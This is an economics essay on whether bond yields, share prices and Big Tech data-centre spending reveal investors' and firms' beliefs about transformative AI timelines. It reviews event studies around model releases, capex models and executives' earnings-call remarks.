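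Andrews and Farboodi (2025) explain in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the price of any asset is the expected value of M × Y, where Y is what the asset will pay and M is the value investors place today on having a little more to spend on the payment date. M is low if investors expect to be so rich by then that extra money will hardly matter to them, or if they expect to be dead. A bond's payment is fixed, so a change in the bond's price mostly reflects a change in M. Inflation can erode the value of that payment, but the US Treasury also sells inflation-protected bonds, known as TIPS.

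A share's value depends on the company's future profits. If Nvidia's share price jumps after a model release, the price alone is not enough to tell whether investors expect the company to sell more chips or now value future money differently.

### Why earlier AGI should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that investors who expected transformative AI soon would demand much higher interest rates. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases savings become scarce, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract them.

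The simplest version of the argument uses a textbook formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ measures impatience, including any risk of dying before the money arrives, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real interest rate of 2%, close to what rich countries have today, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Extinction risk raises ρ, so a 2% chance of extinction each year would add about two percentage points to the interest rate.

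Under the same assumptions, a shift to earlier timelines alone should raise long-term yields and leave short-term ones unchanged. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth will jump from 1% to 30% in 15 years, and an 80% chance that it never will. The real yield on a 20-year bond would be about 2.8%. If the possible jump is ten years away instead of 15, with the same 20% chance, the yield rises to about 3.0%. Yields on bonds that mature within ten years stay at 2%, because those bonds are repaid before the jump could happen.

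The formula also shows why share prices are ambiguous: faster growth can raise or lower them, depending on σ. Suppose dividends grow as fast as the economy. A share is then worth its yearly dividend divided by the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. If σ is 0.5, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 3%, a gap of two percentage points and a share price of 50 times the dividend. Growth of 3% gives an interest rate of 7%, a gap of four points and a share price of 25 times the dividend, half as high. If σ were above 1, faster growth would raise the price instead, and economists usually use values of σ from 0.2 to 2. Fear of extinction would lower share prices whatever the value of σ.

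Higher expected growth does not always raise interest rates. Uncertainty about growth makes people save more as a precaution, which Chow and colleagues account for by subtracting Var/(2σ²) from the real rate, where Var is the variance of growth. Suppose σ is 1 and expected growth rises from 1% to 2%, but its standard deviation rises from 2% to 20%. The real rate then falls from about 2% to 1%. Growth would leave rates unchanged if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours, or if new products made extra money as useful to the rich as it is to everyone else now. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing".

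Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-protected bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. Long-term real interest rates were higher when expected growth was higher. Andrews and Farboodi note that earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or cruder measures of inflation, had found a modest or even negative link. All this evidence comes from ordinary changes in growth, so applying it to growth of 30% is a large extrapolation.

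In the online post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it. In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates.

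The level of interest rates is a poor guide to timeline beliefs, however, because so much else affects it. Treasury yields rose in the summer of 2026, and Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) lists inflation, doubts about the Federal Reserve and above all the government's debt among the reasons. AI companies' borrowing was another. Fortune (2026) reports that large, creditworthy American companies issued about $1.7 trillion of bonds by the end of July, 27% above the previous year's pace. The Wall Street analyst Ed Yardeni argued that buyers of these bonds had less money for Treasuries, so the government had to offer higher yields. An AI boom could therefore raise interest rates through spending on data centres, even if no bond investor had a view on AGI.

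### What happened around 30 model releases

Andrews and Farboodi reduced this problem by looking at bond yields only in the weeks around AI news. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They chose these companies because their models most consistently ranked near the top of a leaderboard based on users' votes.

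Treasury yields fell around the releases, by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days, or two to three weeks, before the release. Companies sometimes show models to outsiders early, which could explain some of that. But in one case that Andrews and Farboodi cite, METR received a version of GPT-4.5 only seven days before the public did.

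Andrews and Farboodi used the harder of Metaculus's two AGI questions to distinguish releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them. They compared the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after it. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

With so few events, a chance run of bad economic news could produce a fall in yields, so they tested their results in three ways:

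- **Random dates.** They drew 5,000 sets of random trading days, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and checked how often these produced changes as large. This assumes that the timing of releases within a year is as good as random.
- **Shifted yields.** They kept the real release dates but slid the record of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for companies timing their releases in response to each other. It also requires 199 days of later data, so they had to drop every release after 7 July 2025.
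- **Rank correlation.** They ranked the releases by the change in the Metaculus date and by the change in yields, then checked whether the two rankings matched more closely than random ones would.

The table gives p-values, adjusted because the researchers tested many bonds at once. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields (or, for the rank correlation, if the two rankings were unrelated). Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

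| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with an earlier forecast | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with an earlier forecast | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with a later forecast | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with a later forecast | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |
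| All 30 | Rank correlation | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The declines are significant only around releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner. The results weaken in the wider window, where more unrelated news can affect yields. For 20-year Treasuries, the rank correlation drops from 0.59 to 0.17.

The random-date and shifted-yield tests compare each group of releases with other dates, so they do not show that the two groups differ. The rank correlation tests this more directly, but it treats the 30 releases as independent. For example, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January 2025 and OpenAI released o3-mini the next day. Their windows are almost identical, so their yield changes and forecast changes will be nearly the same. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, many of them close together, so the true p-value is probably higher than 0.003.

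The pattern did hold up in several other checks. It kept the same direction when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three dates, though dropping some combinations made it insignificant. GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, which could have distorted the result. The result stayed significant for longer-term bonds both when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they replaced the random dates with those of Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, Treasury auctions and official economic statistics.

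Researchers found no clear response in share prices to changes in AI timeline forecasts. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and Nvidia's shares mostly moved as they did around random dates, whether the forecasts had moved earlier or later.

### Open models had the opposite effect

All the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights, or internal parameters, to themselves. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeats the analysis with 24 closed models and 23 open ones.

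Yields fell around releases of closed models, as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose around releases of open ones. Fifteen trading days after a release, the yield on 30-year Treasuries was about 18 basis points lower if the model was closed and 13 higher if it was open. The rise is less certain than the fall, and in some tests it was hard to distinguish from chance. The gap between the two was more consistent across tests. When Björkegren pooled all 47 models, the effect was close to zero.

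| | Andrews and Farboodi | Björkegren |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 30 release dates, four companies | 47 models, eight companies |
| Type of model | Closed | 24 closed, 23 open |
| Period | November 2022 to December 2025 | November 2022 to August 2025 |
| All releases together | Yields fall | Little change |
| Split by direction of forecast change | Yields fall significantly only if forecasts move earlier | No meaningful difference |

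The two studies also date some models differently. Björkegren places xAI's Grok 1.5 in March 2024, while Andrews and Farboodi place it in May. For OpenAI's o1, one uses the preview in September 2024 and the other uses the full version in December. A two-month difference puts a model in a completely different window. The studies measure uncertainty differently too. Björkegren relies mainly on standard errors that allow for correlation between nearby days, and reports that the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 91% to 92% of simulations.

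The last row of the table matters most for timeline beliefs, and the studies' results there conflict less than they appear to. Björkegren's split by forecast direction mixed open and closed models. If yields respond in opposite ways to the two types, the responses could cancel out within each group. Among closed models alone, Björkegren estimated a larger fall in yields when forecasts moved earlier, as Andrews and Farboodi did, but the estimate was extremely imprecise. Andrews and Farboodi also added 14 open releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample and found the same pattern, with less statistical significance.

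A more serious problem for the timeline explanation is that Metaculus forecasts shifted in similar ways around open and closed releases. If expected dates were driving yields, yields should have moved in the same direction around both. Whether the licence was open or closed, which is largely a commercial matter, predicted the direction better. Björkegren cites research finding that open models cost 70% to 90% less to use than closed models of similar ability. An open release may therefore lead investors to expect AI's profits to be spread more widely, or many more firms to borrow to build their own systems.

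Open models also tend to be less capable, and many are Chinese, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yields between stronger and weaker models, or between Chinese and other open models. The apparent effect of licensing could still come from some other, unmeasured difference between open and closed models, or open and closed releases may have coincided with different economic news.

### Why would yields fall?

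Yields fell around impressive releases. Under the Ramsey rule, they would have risen if investors had come to expect AGI sooner. Economists have proposed several explanations for the fall.

Taken literally, the results mean that investors became more pessimistic about growth or less worried about extreme outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi interpreted them this way in an earlier version of their paper, which covered only releases from 2023 and 2024. In the newer version, they calculate that the average release would have lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or 1.47 points over all 30 releases. Alternatively, it would have lowered the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by 0.098 points, or 2.93 points in total.

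Those totals are hard to believe. For the second to be right, investors must have started with a chance of at least 2.9% a year, or about 45% over 20 years, because a probability cannot fall below zero. Björkegren's pooled result suggests the true total may be much smaller, because open releases offset closed ones.

Changes in the risk of extreme outcomes also cannot fully explain the bond price changes. At longer maturities, ordinary Treasuries rose more than inflation-protected ones, perhaps because investors expected less inflation. If investors had only decided that extinction was less likely, both would have risen by the same proportion, because both would be worthless after extinction. Andrews and Farboodi also found little sign that greater uncertainty about growth was responsible.

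Another explanation is that investors expect growth to benefit some people much more than others. Suppose the owners of AI companies get richer while most workers lose income. Workers who expect lower pay will save more and accept a lower return on safe bonds, even as the economy grows quickly. Caleb Maresca has a model along these lines, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the summary. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

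The year before, Maresca (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In that model, households' wealth when AI arrives determines how much automated labour they will control, which substantially raises interest rates beforehand. The same economist thus derived both a rise and a fall in rates from different assumptions, so a fall in yields alone can't show whether investors expect transformative AI sooner or later.

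A savings glut could also push down yields on safe bonds. Rich households save a larger share of their income than others, so if good news about AI makes shareholders richer, they will put some of their gains into these bonds. The economist Ricardo Caballero has built this effect into a model of the AI investment boom. The explanation requires only rising wealth, which could come from current sales as easily as from a belief about AGI.

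AI could also make American public debt safer. In the essay *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending. They cite official estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly over a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of federal debt, now about $32 trillion, and lower yields by about 70 basis points.

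Ten-year yields fell by nine basis points around the 17 releases that Kung and Paron consider. On their figures, about 0.013 percentage points of extra growth a year would explain that fall, which is far short of transformative AI. Their estimate is rough. It implies that 0.1 points of extra growth would lower yields by about 70 basis points, but elsewhere in the essay the figure is 101. It also assumes that Congress would not use the extra revenue to cut taxes.

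Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this explanation in other prices. If investors had come to see government debt as safer, the cost of insuring against an American default should have fallen, but it mostly moved as it did around random dates. The gap between corporate and government yields should also have widened, but it did not widen around the 17 releases that shortened forecasts. The second test is weaker because good news about AI could make corporate debt safer too.

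None of these explanations shows why yields would fall when forecasts moved earlier but not rise when they moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the 13 apparently disappointing releases contained some good news. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI will exist by 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around releases that moved the forecast AGI date earlier, and by 0.5 points around those that moved it later. But this probability was above 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room to rise after that, so the averages depend almost entirely on the earliest releases.

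### Do earlier forecasts explain the fall in yields?

Model quality still confounds the effect of timeline beliefs when releases are sorted by the change in the Metaculus date. Better models would move both the Metaculus forecasts and expectations of next year's productivity, so bond investors who had never heard of AGI and cared only about productivity would still trade in line with the forecasts.

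Separating the two effects would require releases that were equally useful as products but changed forecasts by different amounts. Björkegren came closest by also splitting the 47 releases by leaderboard score, which measures how much users like a model's answers. Splitting by score was no better at predicting yields than splitting by forecast. But Björkegren made these splits one at a time, and the sample of 24 closed models is too small to hold product quality fixed while varying the forecast.

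Short-term bond yields offer another test. In the simple theory, moving AGI from 15 years away to ten affects only bonds that mature after year ten. Around the 17 releases that shortened forecasts, yields on inflation-protected bonds fell most at the shortest maturities, and the fall in two-year yields was significant. Few investors in 2023 or 2024 can have expected AGI within two years. Short-term yields depend heavily on what people expect the Federal Reserve to do, so this pattern looks more like a change in the near-term economic outlook than in the expected date of AGI. But the simple theory also predicts that yields should have risen, so its prediction about maturities may be unreliable too.

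The lack of a response from Nvidia's shares is weak evidence against the product explanation. Better AI products should increase demand for chips, but Nvidia's share price is volatile, and an effect of 2% or 3% would be hard to detect with 30 events. Investors may also have already expected the improvement.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. There is fairly good evidence that bond yields move around the time closed models are released, since Björkegren reproduced the result with a somewhat different list of models. The evidence that these movements reflect beliefs about transformative AI is weaker, because ordinary gains in productivity, wealth or tax revenue could also lower yields. The evidence that yields respond to the expected date of AGI is weaker still.

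### Share prices after ChatGPT

The evidence that investors responded to AI as a useful tool is clearer. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) compared the shares of American companies whose employees do work that ChatGPT could help with or replace against the shares of companies whose employees do not.

Eisfeldt and colleagues began with a US government database that breaks occupations down into 19,265 tasks. They used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to classify whether access to a tool like ChatGPT would at least halve the time each task took without lowering quality. Tasks that would need extra software, such as a connection to a company's own data, got a separate score. The researchers averaged these scores by occupation, then used millions of online employee profiles to find which occupations each company employed. Companies with many analysts and programmers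 scored higher than those with many manual workers.

They then calculated the return from buying the fifth of companies with the highest scores and betting against the fifth with the lowest. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, this portfolio earned over 0.4% a day. By the end of March 2023 it had gained more than 9%. The current version of the paper reports a 5% return over the first two weeks.

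This design can detect effects that a stock index would miss. If half of all companies gain 2% and the other half lose 2%, the index does not move, but a portfolio that buys the winners and bets against the losers earns 4%. So the companies in the S&P 500 could have had large gains and losses even though Andrews and Farboodi found that the index barely responded. Subtracting one group's return from the other's also removes anything that affects all shares equally, such as a change in interest rates.

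Publishing, information and computing companies gained, while finance and transport companies lost value overall. Companies with the most exposed workforces did much better than the rest within finance but worse within real estate, possibly because investors expected new competitors to replace them. Companies with more exposed workforces also did better when Eisfeldt and colleagues compared companies only within the same industry, so a general rise in technology shares does not explain the result.

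A 2024 version of the paper also separated the effect of a company's workforce from the effect of its products. Investors favoured companies that could use AI to cut costs or get more from their staff, as well as companies that sold it. Eisfeldt and colleagues found signs in companies' later hiring and profits that AI was replacing labour, which supports the cost-cutting explanation in particular.

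This evidence comes from a single event, and a different shock in December 2022 could have favoured the same companies. It also doesn't completely rule out timeline beliefs as an explanation. An investor who took ChatGPT as a sign that AGI was near might have bought companies with many office workers, expecting AI to do all of that work eventually. But the ranking measured which tasks a ChatGPT-like tool could speed up, immediately or with additional software, and savings on those tasks are enough to explain the returns without any belief about when AGI will arrive.

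## Could firms be building data centres without expecting AGI soon?

Bond and share prices reflect investors' expectations. Companies that build AI infrastructure reveal something about their own expectations through capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, in this case mainly data centres and chips. An investor can sell a bond within seconds, but a company that builds a data centre commits itself for years. Its directors therefore have to take a view of the future, though that view need not include AGI.

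### How much five companies spend

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), published in June, collects figures for the five companies that are building most of the data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives plans from October for all of them except Oracle.

| Capital expenditure, $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (June forecast) | 2026 (October plans) |
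|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 65 (June figure) |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 785–805 |

Spending was flat until 2023 and then rose more than fivefold in three years. Wachter and Wachter put it at 0.6% of American GDP in 2022 and, on the June forecast, 2.4% in 2026. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s. (These percentages are approximate, because the companies also build abroad.)

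Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and its cloud division, AWS, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026. The rise in Microsoft's spending also looks steeper than it was. Its figures up to 2025 cover financial years ending in June, while the October plan covers calendar year 2026, so the increase from $65 billion to $170 billion took 18 months.

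### A jump in productivity, or a better chance of the next one

Wachter and Wachter calculate how productive the companies must believe AI to be for this spending to pay for itself. A company wants more chips if AI has become more productive, because each chip then earns more. It also wants more if AI may soon become more productive, because the chips it buys now will be running when that happens. The paper's formula for the growth in desired capital contains both reasons:

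K_new / K_old = e^ξ × (Ω(p_new) / Ω(p_old))^(1/(1−α)), where Ω(p) = 1 − p + p·e^((1−α)ξ)

K is the amount of capital the companies want, e^ξ is the factor by which AI's productivity has already jumped, and p is the chance of another jump of the same size in the coming year. α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, which Wachter and Wachter set at one third.

In the model, companies keep buying chips until the last one just covers its yearly cost. That cost is 40% of the purchase price (25% for depreciation and a 15% return for investors). When productivity jumps, every chip earns more, so companies buy more chips, and the extra supply pushes earnings per chip back down towards 40%. If productivity doubles, capital has to double before earnings return to that level. A higher chance of another jump raises *expected* earnings by the factor Ω, so companies also buy more chips.

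To estimate the jump, Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough to replace worn-out equipment. At 25% depreciation, the companies must have owned $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend about $2,452 billion, counting the June forecast for 2026 and an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. If they expanded all at once in 2024 and afterwards only replaced what wore out, that sum would be enough to multiply their capital by 2.69.

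Wachter and Wachter attribute the whole increase to a jump in productivity that happened before 2024. They can do so because they set p close to zero until 2028, when it rises to 50% a year for two years. They call it "admittedly unrealistic" that nobody would foresee this rise, and accept that the estimated jump would be smaller if companies had anticipated it. Their slides from May also list the problem that some spending before 2028 may be a response to the chance of future jumps.

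Their case for choosing 50% makes the assumption harder to defend. They cite Metaculus forecasts and a survey by Grace and colleagues to show how uncertain people are about the coming years. Those forecasts had already moved before most of the spending took place, so managers who took them seriously would have had no reason to wait until 2028.

The formula also gives the result of dropping the assumption, although Wachter and Wachter do not make the calculation that follows. Suppose that p rose from 0 to 50% before the building began, and that the next jump would be as large as the last. The realised jump, e^ξ, then has to satisfy

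e^ξ × (0.5 + 0.5·e^(2ξ/3))^1.5 = 2.69

The solution is about 1.89, and the better chance of another jump accounts for the remaining factor of 1.42. Because the two factors multiply, it is natural to compare their logarithms. The logarithm of 1.42 is 36% of the logarithm of 2.69, so on these assumptions, belief about the future accounts for 36% of the rise in desired capital.

| Chance of another jump next year | Size of that jump | Realised jump needed | Share of the rise due to belief about the future |
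|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 2.69-fold | 0% |
| 10% | same as the realised one | 2.40-fold | 12% |
| 25% | same as the realised one | 2.14-fold | 23% |
| 50% | same as the realised one | 1.89-fold | 36% |
| 50% | 4.9-fold | none | 100% |

In the last row, AI has not become more productive, and companies are building only because they hope it will. Every row leads to the same desired capital, so we cannot tell from the spending data which row is right.

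None of these jumps amounts to AGI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Wachter and Wachter calculate would multiply the AI sector's output by about 22. That equals roughly three more jumps of the size they estimate. So the spending up to 2027 requires the companies to believe in a large improvement, but one far smaller than Amodei describes.

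The same formula can give a rough estimate of how a change in AGI timelines affects desired capital. Suppose that AGI would be a single 22-fold jump, with the same chance of arriving each year until it does. Directors who expect a 50% chance of AGI within 30 years would then put the chance of it arriving next year at 2.3%, while directors who expect a 50% chance within ten years would put it at 6.7%. Moving from the first view to the second would raise desired capital by 42%.

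That is a large effect for a modest change in next year's odds. The calculation assumes that whoever owns today's chips will collect the profits from AGI. The effect would be smaller if directors expected governments to tax those profits heavily, or expected AGI to need a different kind of chip. It could be larger for data centres that take several years to build, because the chance of AGI over all of those years would matter.

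The figure of 2.69 is uncertain. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027 makes up 44% of the total, but no company had given formal guidance for that year when they wrote. Using the October plans for 2026 instead of the June forecast raises the result only slightly, to about 2.73. Timing has a much larger effect. In the slides, the result rises to between 3.4 and 5.0 if the companies expanded towards the end of the period, as the yearly figures suggest they did.

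Wachter and Wachter also note that the formula measures the jump managers *believe* has happened, and that this jump has not yet appeared in productivity statistics. They suggest that output takes time to catch up while companies install new capital. But productivity gains would also be missing if the companies were building for an improvement that had not happened yet.

### Do sales explain the building?

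Cloud companies are selling about as much computing power as they can supply. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that revenue from Microsoft's Azure grew 48% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Google Cloud's more than doubled. Azure's revenue for the quarter was $33.2 billion, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, but it blamed suppliers for delivering capacity late.

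A company must invest much more when its sales are growing fast than when they are flat. If it has $100 billion of equipment that depreciates by a quarter each year, it must spend $25 billion a year to maintain that stock. To expand the stock by 40% in a year, it must spend $65 billion, or 2.6 times as much. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

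Wachter and Wachter's five companies started with $620 billion of capital. If they had expanded it at that 40% rate every year from 2024, they would have needed to spend about $790 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, which is very close to current plans and estimates. The match is partly luck, since the companies spent less than this in 2024 and 2025, and much of their capital does not serve cloud customers. Still, directors who expected 40% growth to continue could justify budgets of this size without thinking about AGI.

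The short life of the equipment also limits how much distant AGI dates can affect spending. About 65% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. A server bought in 2026 will be near the end of its life by 2032. A shift in AGI forecasts from 2060 to 2045 therefore gives Alphabet no reason to buy more servers today, though a shift from 2040 to 2030 could. The other 35% went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years, so later dates could affect that spending.

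Current sales are not paying for all of this. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had a combined $62.4 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after operating costs and capital expenditure) over the past 12 months, down 70% from a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. The companies are relying on future revenue, but so does any business that doubles its capacity every two years, so their low cash flow is not a sign that they are counting on AGI.

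Orders are stronger evidence than growth forecasts because customers have signed contracts, but a few AI developers placed many of the largest orders. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* lists commitments by OpenAI to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and a reported $300 billion from Oracle. Amazon says OpenAI will also use two gigawatts of capacity running on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Wachter and Wachter based their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on that deal and on a five-gigawatt contract with Anthropic.

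OpenAI's three commitments total $588 billion over several years. On Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion in July 2026. To meet these commitments, OpenAI needs very fast growth or continued funding from investors, some of whom may invest because they expect AGI.

An investor's belief about AGI can affect Amazon's spending through ordinary customer orders. GeekWire reports that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy told CNBC the OpenAI partnership was already in the company's projections when it announced $200 billion of capital spending for 2026. Amazon's directors could have approved that budget without any view on AGI, but it might still have been smaller if OpenAI's backers had not expected AGI until 2050. Controlling for orders would hide this effect of the backers' beliefs on Amazon's spending.

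### Rivalry, finance and optimism

Competition can push total investment above what the market will support. Wachter and Wachter cite the economists Dasgupta and Stiglitz, who showed in 1980 that when the winner of a research race takes most of the market, each company invests as though it might win. If five companies each build for 40% of a market, they build twice the capacity the market needs.

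Wachter and Wachter repeated their calculation for each company, assuming that it expected to be the only survivor in 2027. Amazon's spending implied a twofold jump in productivity, Meta's 2.5-fold, Alphabet's 3.1-fold, Microsoft's 3.6-fold and Oracle's 6.1-fold. They infer that the companies must believe in a large jump even if each ignores its rivals.

That conclusion is too strong. A company that hoped to take over its rivals' customers would also want several times as much capital, even if AI had not become more productive. Access to a technology that all the companies can buy also doesn't easily explain why their figures differ so much. Oracle had very little capital in 2022 and later won a very large order from OpenAI, which probably explains its figure better than unusual optimism about AI.

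Companies can race to build data centres without expecting AGI soon, since they also compete for ordinary cloud customers. When they compete to build AGI, a company's own forecast may matter less than what it thinks its rivals believe. A director who expects AGI in 2045 might still build as much as a competitor who is preparing for it in 2030, for fear of losing staff and customers in the meantime.

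Cheap finance could not have caused a boom of this size by itself. In Wachter and Wachter's model, if investors accepted a return of 10% instead of 15%, desired capital would rise by only 22%. For finance alone to produce the 2.69-fold increase, the required return would have to fall to about −4%, which means investors would have to be willing to lose money. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has, if anything, gone up.

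Money has been plentiful, however. InternetUA reports that the companies increasingly borrow, sell shares and sign multibillion-dollar deals with partners to pay for data centres. Meta's debt rose from $28.8 billion in September 2025 to $83.7 billion in June 2026. Borrowing let it build faster than its profits alone would have allowed, but the lenders must have had some reason to expect repayment.

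High share prices can also encourage investment, whatever raised them. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which investors temporarily overestimate the return on AI capital. They bid up its price, and companies build more because the market values a new data centre at more than it costs. In the model, capital grows at the rate ψ·log q − δ, where q is the market value of capital divided by its replacement cost, δ is the depreciation rate and ψ measures how strongly companies' investment responds to q.

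Caballero's model differs from most accounts of a bubble in that the investment may not be wasted once investors see their mistake. AI capital shifts income to its owners, and the resulting savings glut eventually lowers interest rates, which makes a larger stock of capital affordable. When the optimism fades, prices fall, but the data centres stay in use if companies have already installed enough capital. If investors learn the truth before then, the economy returns to where it began.

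Investors in this model hold a mistaken belief about returns, which does not include a date for AGI. Expecting AGI soon could cause that mistake, but so could hype or a few years of excellent sales. The model therefore shows that optimism can sustain investment without a timeline belief, but Caballero does not estimate how much optimism there was. Interest rates in the model rise during the boom and fall only later, so the model does not support the idea that low rates started the boom.

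### What executives say they are building for

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made the clearest public statement that AI timelines affect a company's budget. In a September 2025 interview, reported by Smith (2025) in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate" but that building too slowly was the greater risk. His reason was that Meta might plan for superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans, in five years and then find that it was possible in three.

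A month later, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg told investors that people's timelines for superintelligence ranged from a few years to seven or more. He said Meta would build early to be ready for "the most optimistic cases". If superintelligence took longer, the company would use the spare computing power to improve its advertising and recommendations. At worst, it would slow construction for a while until it needed the capacity it had already built.

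On this account, Meta does not have to think early superintelligence likely. If it builds too soon, its existing products can eventually use the extra capacity, so its losses are limited to some depreciation and a period of idle equipment. The more of that capacity its products can use, the less likely early superintelligence has to be to justify the risk. Commercial success therefore strengthens the effect of the belief on investment, which makes their effects especially hard to separate.

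Other remarks on the same call point to ordinary demand. Zuckerberg said Meta kept building capacity for what seemed an aggressive assumption, then finding that it could profitably use more, especially in its existing business. Susan Li, the finance chief, said spending would grow in 2026 on the superintelligence lab, on AI for existing products and on things unrelated to AI, and that the lab's needs were growing fastest. This is the closest any of the companies has come to splitting the increase by purpose, but the lab's share doesn't measure spending on AGI because its models also go into Meta's products.

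By July 2026, Meta's emphasis had shifted to the commercial value of AI. In the opening remarks of Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg still spoke of getting closer to "personal superintelligence" but gave no dates for it. Meta told investors that AI was improving every major part of its business, that it planned to sell AI agents and services to businesses, and that outsiders were offering to buy its computing power for much more than it had cost. Advertising revenue had grown 27% in a year. Since the third quarter of 2025, quarterly capital expenditure had risen from $19.4 billion to $31.1 billion, and free cash flow had fallen from $10.6 billion to $784 million.

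Meta's spending continued to rise after Zuckerberg stopped using dates to justify it. The dates may never have been essential, or they may have led Meta to start early and then continue because of sales. Investors had also become more worried about cash by 2026, so Zuckerberg had good reason to talk about revenue whatever he privately believed.

Other companies give mainly commercial reasons. Jassy called the growth of AWS a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said AWS could have a trillion dollars in revenue within five to ten years. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence on Amazon's or Alphabet's October 2026 earnings calls. Yet Alphabet plans to spend about 3.8 times as much in 2026 as it did in 2024, slightly more than Meta's 3.6 times.

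If talk of early superintelligence reflected the main motive for building, Meta should have expanded much faster than Alphabet. It did not, but this is weak evidence against that idea, because people at Alphabet, including Hassabis, also hold views on AGI. Executives also choose their words for shareholders, who seem to care a lot about current revenue. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, although cloud revenue had doubled, and Chittum reports that disappointing growth in Google Search was one of investors' concerns.

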